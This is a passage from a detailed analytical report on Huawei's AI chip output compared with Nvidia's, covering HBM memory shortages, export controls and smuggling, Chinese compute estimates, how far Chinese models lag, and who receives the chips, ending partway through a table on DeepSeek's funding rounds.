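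Huawei compares better with Nvidia when output is measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic. By that measure, Huawei's output would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, again assuming it uses only Chinese HBM. Memory speed is the fairer measure for generating answers to users, while arithmetic is fairer for training.

Huawei's 1% share also depends on Nvidia's choices. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but Nvidia originally planned about 1,000. If Nvidia returned to that plan with the same supply of HBM, it could make only about a quarter as many chips, and Huawei's share would rise to roughly 4%. The 2028 forecast also leaves out Huawei chips that need no HBM. If Huawei made 1.5 million of them, twice the 2026 number, and each matched an H100, its share would be about 2.5%.

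### Why other forecasts differ

| Source | Huawei's chips in 2025 | In 2026 | In 2027 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 805,000 (all sources) | 250,000–300,000 | Not given | Not given |
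| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | 1.2 million | Over 5 million | Not given | Not given |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Not given | Under 4% in 2026 |

The estimates for 2026 range from 250,000 to more than 5 million chips, mostly because they assume different things about memory. Patel and colleagues' low figure is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 for Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, partly because they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then built the 950PR with what seems to be slower memory and planned to make 750,000 of them. Whether those chips should count fully depends on how useful they turn out to be.

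McGuire expects the gap to widen under any plausible assumption about Huawei's production. In his high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share falls from 5% to 2% because Nvidia also makes more chips and improves each one faster. He calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. He uses this to argue against loosening export controls, but Epoch AI's more detailed model produces a similar result. His median estimate for 2025 now looks too low, because both more detailed estimates put that year's production at about 800,000 chips.

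The optimists mostly compare products rather than total output. The investment newsletter convequity, in *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, expects the Ascend 960 to match Nvidia's Blackwell generation and Huawei's clusters to outperform Nvidia's. The table shows why the same specifications can support both this view and Epoch AI's.

| Chip | Launch | 4-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
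|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Around the end of 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | About 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | About 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | On sale | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 | 22 |

Huawei's 960DT should read memory faster than Nvidia's B300 but perform less than a third as many calculations per second. By the time it arrives, Nvidia will already be selling Rubin. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind in chip performance until at least 2030.

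Xu's claim that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia in China, which Huxiu also reports, is consistent with these estimates because it covers only the Chinese market, where the US and Chinese governments both restrict Nvidia's sales. Xu gave no figures to support the claim.

### The 2027 roadmap and its missing memory

In September 2026 Huawei announced that it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and a second version, the 960PR, in the third quarter (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of its original schedule (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). McGuire wrote in 2025 that Huawei would have no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027, so that date is now earlier too. An earlier launch does not mean that Huawei can make more chips, and Xu admitted that supply was far below Chinese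 demand and urged suppliers to produce more and faster.

By early November, Huawei had told some customers that the 960DT would run largely on HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to a report by The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) dates the request to early December, but Stan's article appeared on 4 November. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the American rules against such sales.

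Smugglers exploit a gap in those rules, which restrict chip packages based on the processor, not the memory attached to it. They have Korean HBM bonded to processors too weak to be useful, ship the packages to Hong Kong, carry them into mainland China and remove the memory there with heat. Many stacks crack or warp on the way. The Information's report on this smuggling relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes, so it is unclear how many chips this route could supply.

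High-bandwidth memory is expensive. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, the memory for one 960DT would cost $32,000 to $48,000. By comparison, Huawei's prospective price in September for an entire 950DT card was at least 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000.

That price also weakens the case that Huawei's chips are good value. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, which gave Nvidia's chip 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory speed per dollar. If the 950DT costs $37,000, the B300 provides about six times as much arithmetic per dollar and almost twice the memory speed per dollar.

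State subsidies could cover the cost for a few important customers, but smuggling would be a very costly way to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls that amount implausible even at $15 a gigabyte, or more than $40 billion in total. At the Shenzhen price, it would cost roughly $300–450 billion, several times the combined registered capital of all three phases of the Big Fund.

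### More Chinese memory

CXMT offers a slower but more reliable source of HBM. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them, or 600,000, for HBM. That is about 18 times the level at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips with the computing power of 12–18 million H100s a year, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. This estimate also depends on better chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will make the Ascend 980 in 2030, which would do about three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the 960.

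State money can ease this limit more than any other by 2030. It can pay for factories, and CXMT can still buy many of the tools it needs from Japan. But Chinese AI chips would still lag Nvidia's, and Nvidia will probably make much more in 2030 than in 2028.

Huawei is also designing its own memory. In September 2025 it announced that the 950PR would use in-house HBM, Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI doubts that this memory is HBM, because it is only half as fast as the memory in the older 910C and a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies.

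A more ambitious design is due at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. Huawei's paper describes a memory stack with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as in HBM4, the current standard, according to Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*. The speed of a stack is

memory speed = number of data lines × bits per second on each line.

A connection twice as wide as HBM4's can match its bandwidth with each line running at half the speed. That could suit a Chinese memory maker whose chips are slower than its rivals'.

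Huawei joins the layers by bonding five whole wafers together, so it cannot discard bad dies before stacking them. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 59% of the stacks will. A conference paper shows that a company has a design, and perhaps some working samples, but not when it could make millions of them. Research grants can pay for the design, but volume production would need much the same factories and experience that CXMT is trying to build.

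### Larger systems

Xu has said since 2025 that Huawei's strategy is to build large systems with chips made on the process nodes "practically available to the Chinese mainland", according to Verdict. By September 2026, customers had installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Each system holds up to 384 chips, so 1,000 of them could hold 384,000, more than half of the 910Cs that Huawei made in 2025.

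Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The numbers are not directly comparable because all the chips in Nvidia's rack can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a system, so data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. The design works best for models that divide their parameters into many "experts" and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over many chips makes up for each chip's weakness, and the chips exchange only small messages.

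Large systems help developers get more out of the available chips, but they do not increase the number of chips. All 320,000 of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei wants to have a cluster by 2028 that performs 4 sextillion 4-bit operations a second. That would take about 1 million Ascend 960s, roughly all that Huawei could make that year with Chinese HBM.

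Huawei has already cut its planned Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. An expert quoted in SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) attributes the cut to shortages of HBM and production capacity. Another possible reason is that a smaller system is easier to keep running at full speed. The new version uses 5,500 optical modules of Huawei's own design in place of 48,000 standard ones, which saves more than 550 kilowatts.

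Chinese companies need the least foreign help with the infrastructure and software that support the chips. The state can pay for power, optical links and data centres. Software takes longer, but in September 2026 DeepSeek released tools that let developers use the same programming interface for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, so each customer has less code to rewrite.

### Stacked logic and EUV

Huawei's long-term plan for making denser chips without EUV is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two dies and bonds them face to face. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the die. Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process with 5 nm-class layers by 2031.

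Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first. It reports that its 2026 phone chip has 54% more transistors in the same area, uses 41% less power and runs up to 13% faster. Huawei measured the power saving with the chip slowed down, so the chip cannot deliver the full power saving and the speed gain at the same time. Phone chips are also much easier to stack than AI chips. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone dies work but only 12% of 800 mm² AI dies do, so about half of two-die phone stacks would work, compared with about 1% of AI stacks. AI chips also produce far more heat.

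Huawei therefore doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack logic in 2028, using a much denser process. State money can buy most of the tools for bonding two layers, but Huawei may need three or more layers to reach its 2031 target, and export controls cover some of the tools for that. LogicFolding also uses about twice as many logic dies per chip and doesn't add any HBM on its own.

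A Chinese EUV machine would deal with the density problem directly, but it is further away. Yu said in September 2026 that it was still in development. Once the Shenzhen prototype can expose wafers, engineers will still have to make it fast and reliable enough for a factory, and SMIC will need to develop a process for it. The state can fund rival attempts at the light source and the optics, but these later steps must be done in order. Epoch AI expects no Chinese machine to be ready for advanced production before 2030.

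Even an early success with EUV would not be enough by itself for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. If SMIC could somehow match the density of TSMC's best process in 2028, Nvidia's lead over Huawei would fall from about 100 times to 50. If Huawei could also stack two layers by then, the lead would fall to roughly 25 times, but Huawei would still have only an eleventh of Nvidia's HBM. EUV becomes more valuable as CXMT expands, because better logic dies are of little use to Huawei without enough memory.

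## Does the strategy speed up or slow down Chinese AI?

China's drive for self-sufficiency both speeds up and slows down Chinese AI. Chinese factories supply computing power that American export controls would otherwise deny to Chinese developers, but Beijing's limits on Nvidia keep those developers from getting chips they could otherwise buy legally. So far, the shortage of computing power has done less to weaken the best Chinese models than to limit how many people can use them and raise the price they pay.

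### All the compute within reach

Chinese developers can use Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented in foreign data centres. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimated the size of each source, mostly for chips acquired by the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
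| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts, but it understates how useful those chips are. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s but are good at running models for users. The smuggling figure is much less reliable. News of a single alleged scheme, worth $2.6 billion, raised Zakaria's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

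His colleague Nick Corvino worked from demand instead, in ChinaTalk's companion article, and the two compared results only when they had finished. Corvino estimated that serving Chinese AI users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents running without a break. If installed chips are busy 55% of the time, that requires 431,000 of them. Training requires another 128,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment:

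(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino's depends on his assumption of 20%. He would have got 5.6 million with 10% and 1.9 million with 30%. His last step may also count idle time twice, since the 55% already allows for some of it. The chips doing useful work average about 271,000 over a year, and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

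A reader of Zakaria's article pointed out that a Chinese official said the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, down from earlier. That figure covers only chips they bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Zakaria's numbers for the same chips come to about 6% of a world total of 20 million, so the two sources roughly agree on the chips they both count. His full count of 2.8 million is 14% of the world total, compared with about 5 million owned by Google alone.

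How much the rented chips help with training is debatable. Their distance from China should matter little, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another. Zakaria, however, doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because data takes longer to travel to and from distant data centres. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than distance.

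Large training runs also need many chips in one place, and Chinese sites are small by American standards. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) measured the cooling units in satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. From the heat those units could remove, they estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Three of the buildings were running, and they inferred from Huawei's past chip sales that these three hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.

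Together, the chips at the Horinger campus equal about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power, or roughly 40% of what Zakaria thinks all Chinese developers can use worldwide. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

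### The H200s that did not arrive

Erich Grunewald, an AI chip researcher, forecast that China would acquire compute equivalent to 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100s per B300, his central forecast is equivalent to 800,000 H100s.

| Source | Forecast share | H100-equivalents | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 | 60% | 480,000 | About 20,000 known deliveries |
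| Huawei chips made in China | 25% | 200,000 | 530,000–880,000 for the year, depending on delays |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made illegally abroad | 15% | 120,000 | Unknown |

Grunewald's total may still be about right, though for the wrong reasons. He expected a shortage of HBM to hold Huawei back, but about half of the chips Huawei planned for 2026 use slower memory instead.

The missing H200s are the clearest way China's strategy slows its AI in the short term, because Washington had approved many of the sales and Beijing held them up. Letting in the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have raised the compute available to Chinese developers by about a fifth. Those chips equal at least two thirds of Huawei's output for the year. McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations considers a larger case, in which China imports 3 million H200s in 2026. That would provide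 more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, but the American licences probably covered no more than a million chips.

### What $100 million buys

The table compares what a developer with $100 million could buy. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

| Chip and price | Number of chips | 4-bit arithmetic (exaflops) | Memory speed (petabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 at $40,000 | 2,500 | 34 | 20 |
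| Ascend 950DT at $20,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Ascend 950DT at 250,000 yuan ($37,255) | 2,684 | 5 | 11 |

The two dollar prices in the first rows are Epoch AI's assumptions. The yuan price comes from Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), whose sources said Huawei had raised its quotes by 20–50% in two months.

Huawei's less mature software widens the gap in practice. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) compared Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, a B300 sold with an ordinary processor. The Nvidia chip has about five times the raw computing speed in the same number format, but Cunningham estimates that it trains models eight to ten times as fast. Software, communication delays and breakdowns therefore widen the gap by a further factor of 1.6 to 2.

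When a model answers users, memory speed matters more and the gap shrinks to about three to one. At the higher 950DT price, the $100 million spent on Nvidia chips would therefore buy seven to nine times as much training as the same money spent on 950DTs, but only about three times as much capacity to serve users. Electricity hardly changes the comparison, since Cunningham estimates the two chips use about the same energy for each piece of text they generate.

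However, Washington bars the B300 from China, so most of this gap results from American policy. Comparing Huawei's 950DT with the H200 is a better test of Beijing's policy. A Chinese university agreed to pay about $65,000 per H200 card in October 2026. At that price, $100 million buys 3.0 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 2.7 from the 950DT at Huawei's higher price, so the 950DT looks like a reasonable purchase.

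But scarcity has pushed up the price of the H200, which had roughly tripled in a year. If free imports cut its price to a third, $100 million would buy about 9 exaflops, more than three times what the same money buys from Huawei. This is only a rough estimate of what developers lose by not being able to import freely, because there is so little evidence on prices.

### Insurance against a cut-off

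The long-term case for paying more is that Washington can stop exports at any time, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. Suppose $100 million a year buys 9 exaflops of imported chips or 2.7 exaflops of Chinese ones, and imports stop in any given year with probability p. A developer that relies on imports gets on average

9 × (1 − p) exaflops a year.

That average falls below 2.7 only if p is above 70%, so imports give more expected compute unless a cut-off is very likely. But a country may still accept less compute on average to avoid the worst case, as people do with money when they buy insurance, because it cannot build a chip industry in the year it loses its suppliers. However, chips that a developer already owns would keep working after a cut-off, so the loss would grow gradually as those chips wore out and foreign rivals bought better ones.

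China can also import Nvidia chips while building its own chip industry. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so importing more H200s would take few sales from it today. The argument for keeping them out is mainly about Huawei's software, which improves as customers report faults. Developers with plenty of Nvidia chips would have less reason to adapt their models to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI adds that working with developers could show Huawei early what the next generation of models will need.

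There is some evidence that this is happening. 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Huawei jointly specified large Ascend systems to process long texts faster and more cheaply. But Epoch AI considers the process still at an early stage. It says Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

Domestic chips are also only partial insurance against losing foreign supply. Huawei's chips still depend on foreign memory and on the foreign machines SMIC uses to make them, so a complete cut-off would disrupt their production too.

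### What Chinese chips have trained

Developers first pre-train a model on trillions of pieces of text, which usually takes more compute than any other single run. They then improve its behaviour in post-training, often by having it generate many answers and rewarding the best. Generating those answers resembles serving users, so it suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does.

| Model or project | Work on Chinese chips | Number of chips |
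|---|---|---|
| Meituan's LongCat 2.0 | All training and serving | More than 50,000 |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | Training | About 6,000 |
| DeepSeek's R2 | Failed attempt at training | Not known |
| DeepSeek's V4 | Serving and some training | About 16,000 |
| Zhipu's GLM models | Training at a partly finished site | Not known |
| DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia | Serving only, as planned | At least 160,000 |

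LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026 by the delivery company Meituan, is the strongest evidence that China can train a large model without Nvidia. A standard rule gives the arithmetic needed for pre-training:

operations = 6 × active parameters × pieces of text.

LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham therefore estimates that training took about 10²⁵ operations, which 50,000 chips could finish in about 33 days. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests Meituan used the 910B or something similar.

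Meituan reports that it finished the run without returning to an earlier version of the model. It has not published how long the run took or how often chips failed, so outsiders cannot compare its cost with that of a run on Nvidia chips. LongCat's test scores are close to those of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and well below those of the best models.

Training a stronger model would take longer. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, needed a little over twice as much arithmetic as LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs could do that in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, whereas 50,000 GB300s could in theory do it in about five. The final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute a developer spends on a model, because engineers first test many designs. If each test takes ten times as long, they can try far fewer designs.

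DeepSeek has used Huawei's chips more cautiously. Huawei sent engineers to help it train R2 on them, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's. It later adapted V4 to Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training, but nothing public shows that it used them for pre-training.

In a leaked transcript of a July investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for serving users but too favourable to Huawei for pre-training.

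DeepSeek's next purchase follows the same pattern. It wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to serve users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Huawei promotes the 950DT for training, but DeepSeek has no current plans to use it that way. The order may take more than a year to fill, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026). On paper, the chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, almost exactly what Huawei has at Horinger.

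Zhipu is less cautious. 华侨网 reports that the company has built a data centre that uses Chinese chips, with a planned capacity of about one gigawatt, and already trains its GLM models on part of it. If those models are competitive, they will be better evidence than LongCat that Chinese chips can support leading AI work.

### Why the models are only months behind

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a good guide to the gap between China and the United States. Using a set of general benchmarks, Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October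 2026) reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks.

The measured gap depends as much on the type of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models may therefore seem closer than they are, partly because developers tune them for well-known tests. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, similarly thinks that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

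Even ten months is a short lag for developers with so much less compute. One reason is that a single training run uses a small part of a country's compute. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. All the compute Zakaria counted could do that work in about an hour at full speed. A national shortage therefore does not stop a few well-funded developers from training good models. SemiAnalysis scores V3 at 94.1 on a set of benchmarks, just below OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5.

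Chinese developers have also reduced the compute they need. LongCat uses only about 3% of its parameters for any one piece of text, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 33. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the American controls of 2022, Chinese research shifted towards such savings, including smaller models and ways to adapt models with less compute. The timing is consistent with scarcity having encouraged efficiency, but does not prove it. Efficient methods also cannot fully explain the puzzle, because American developers can use them too.

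Followers can catch up with less compute than the leader used because they can read published research and avoid designs that failed elsewhere. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the final training run takes a fifth of a project's compute, a follower that could skip every experiment would need only a fifth as much as the leader. In practice it can skip only some of them, and neither method helps much with overtaking the leader, because both require a better model to learn from.

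A simple model shows how a large gap in compute can produce a short lag. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by the same factor every year, then

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly factor).

By Zakaria's figures, the rest of the world has about six times as much compute as Chinese developers. If the yearly factor is ten, this gap means a lag of about nine months. If copying halves the compute a follower needs, the lag falls to about six months. Without copying, even a gap of 25 to one would mean a lag of only 17 months.

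The factor of ten is an assumption. According to Stanford's AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in less than two years. That is a sign that costs fall quickly, but it measures the price of using a model, not the compute needed to train one. If the yearly factor were three, the sixfold gap would mean a lag of about 20 months, longer than any of the benchmarks show.

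### Where the shortage shows

The shortage is much easier to see in services than in test scores. DeepSeek said that scarce high-end compute severely limited how many requests its largest model, V4-Pro, could handle, according to 华侨网. DeepSeek expected to cut the model's price sharply in the second half of 2026, once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume, but the 950DT systems were then delayed until around the end of the year.

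Cunningham estimates that with 16,000 Huawei chips, DeepSeek could process 11–17 trillion pieces of text a day if it mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash, but only 3–5 trillion with V4-Pro. He puts daily demand at 3–10 trillion, not counting DeepSeek's free chat service. The company can therefore serve most customers if they accept the smaller model.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is short of compute too. Reuters reports that the chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX doubled its deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips in 2026, partly by giving up chips it had set aside for itself. Rising prices are another sign of the shortage. Huawei's 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 in September, and the older 910C rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei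 has also put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home.

These shortages are hard to reconcile with Corvino's assumption that 80% of China's chips are idle at any moment. Either many of the idle chips are too old, too scattered or too hard to program to be of much use, or Chinese companies have fewer chips than he thinks and use them more.

Demand may also be growing faster than supply. Corvino calculates that China would need about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if the work of serving users doubled during the year, and about 11 million if it grew fivefold. Chinese chips would add about 1.1 million to the existing 2.8 million, not counting any new imports, smuggling or foreign rental.

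A shortage of capacity to serve users could eventually affect the models too. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. He also argues that continued investment depends on real revenue from AI. A company that has to turn customers away gets less feedback and less revenue.

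## Who gains AI capability from the strategy?

Most of the Chinese AI chips that outsiders can trace have gone to large companies, including Huawei. Small companies, universities and foreign users gain mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download but still need hardware to run. China's armed forces also use Chinese AI chips, but there is no public estimate of how many.

### Who gets the chips

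Neither Huawei nor the government publishes a list of buyers. The table combines company statements, tenders and anonymous reports with Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger.

| User | Chinese AI chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger campus | About 113,000 | Estimate from satellite images and past sales |
| ByteDance | 100,000 from Iluvatar CoreX in 2026, plus unknown numbers from Huawei and Cambricon | Anonymous sources |
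| China Mobile | About 64,000 | A 2024 tender for almost 8,000 servers, assuming eight chips in each |
| Meituan | More than 50,000 | The company's own account |
| DeepSeek | About 16,000, with at least 160,000 more planned | A leaked transcript and anonymous sources |
| Universities | Unknown | Small, scattered tenders |
| The military | Unknown | Patents and tenders that rarely give numbers |

Even if all of Meituan's chips came from Huawei, the table accounts for only about 240,000 installed Huawei chips. Huawei made about 800,000 in 2025 alone, so we can only guess where most of them went.

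Huawei seems to make many allocation decisions itself. It is weighing DeepSeek's order against those of other customers, according to the Bloomberg report relayed by Сизов. DeepSeek's order would take half of the 320,000 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Huawei also has to divide advanced manufacturing capacity between AI chips and phones. Huxiu reports that Yu Chengdong said in September that it could still broadly meet the phone business's needs. If the government wanted AI above all else, it could press Huawei to make fewer phones, but there is no public sign that it has.

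Price also determines who gets chips. Huxiu calculates that the rise in the price of Huawei's 950PR during 2026 adds about 20 million yuan to an order for 1,000 cards. That is a small sum for ByteDance, which raised its 2026 investment budget by at least 25%. According to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), the company is giving Chinese chips a larger share of that budget, partly to reduce its political risks and partly because Beijing wants it to.

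ByteDance also has enough money to try several suppliers. ARY News' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) reported in June that ByteDance was negotiating to buy chips from Iluvatar and Baidu. Iluvatar would become ByteDance's third large Chinese supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026). By September, Iluvatar had doubled its deliveries.

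The largest companies would still buy far more from Nvidia if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards for about $35 billion, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Morgan Stanley expects all Chinese suppliers together to earn less than that, $21 billion, from AI chips in 2026. Nvidia may fill only 5–10% of the orders, or roughly 150,000–300,000 cards. The orders may exaggerate demand, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order more than they need.

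Nvidia's best chips are available in China only at very high prices. A server with eight B300s rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan in four months of 2026, according to 凤凰网, and now costs more than five times as much as in most countries. That comes to about 2.4 million yuan per chip, enough to buy nine or ten of Huawei's 950DT cards. By Cunningham's estimates, Nvidia's chip trains models eight to ten times as fast as Huawei's and serves users about three times as fast. At these prices, Huawei's chips cost about the same as Nvidia's for a given amount of training and about a third as much for serving the same number of users. The comparison slightly favors Huawei because the Nvidia price includes the rest of the server.

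### State clouds, local centres and vouchers

State telecoms companies are large buyers of Chinese chips. Makers of Huawei-based servers won most of China Mobile's 2024 tender, and China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the national computing network under its draft plan. Both companies rent out computing power, so the final users could be ministries, state-owned companies or start-ups. Purchasing records rarely identify these users.

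Universities buy far fewer chips. The October H200 order mentioned earlier was for two cards, whereas DeepSeek wants 160,000 from Huawei. Researchers can also rent chips or use shared centres, so they can use more than they buy.

Local governments have built many computing centres that could serve universities and small companies, but Reuters reported in July 2025 that such centres were using only about 20–30% of their capacity. Many were far from customers or used chips that were hard to combine with those elsewhere. The usage figure may be out of date, since demand grew quickly in 2026.

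Small centres are also poorly suited to large training runs, which need their chips in one place. A hundred centres with 500 chips each have as many chips as the cluster that trained Meituan's LongCat 2.0, but they could not easily do the same job. They are better suited to adapting existing models and answering users' questions. Connecting them in a national network would help customers find idle chips for this work, but would not turn them into one large training cluster.

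Some cities give small companies computing vouchers that cover part of the bill for renting chips from an approved centre. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that at least 17 cities had promised vouchers, typically worth $140,000–280,000. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the larger sum buys 140,000 chip-hours, or 16 chips for a year. That is 5% of what DeepSeek used for the final training run of its V3 model. A voucher can therefore help a start-up adapt a model or test a product, but not train a leading model from scratch. The centre also gets a paying customer for chips that might otherwise stand idle.

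### DeepSeek's new shareholders

According to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026), DeepSeek's only source of capital until 2026 was High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. DeepSeek then raised about 155 billion yuan in two rounds. The table draws on 凤凰网's summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* and on reports about each round.

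| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| From Liang | About 20 billion yuan | Not known |
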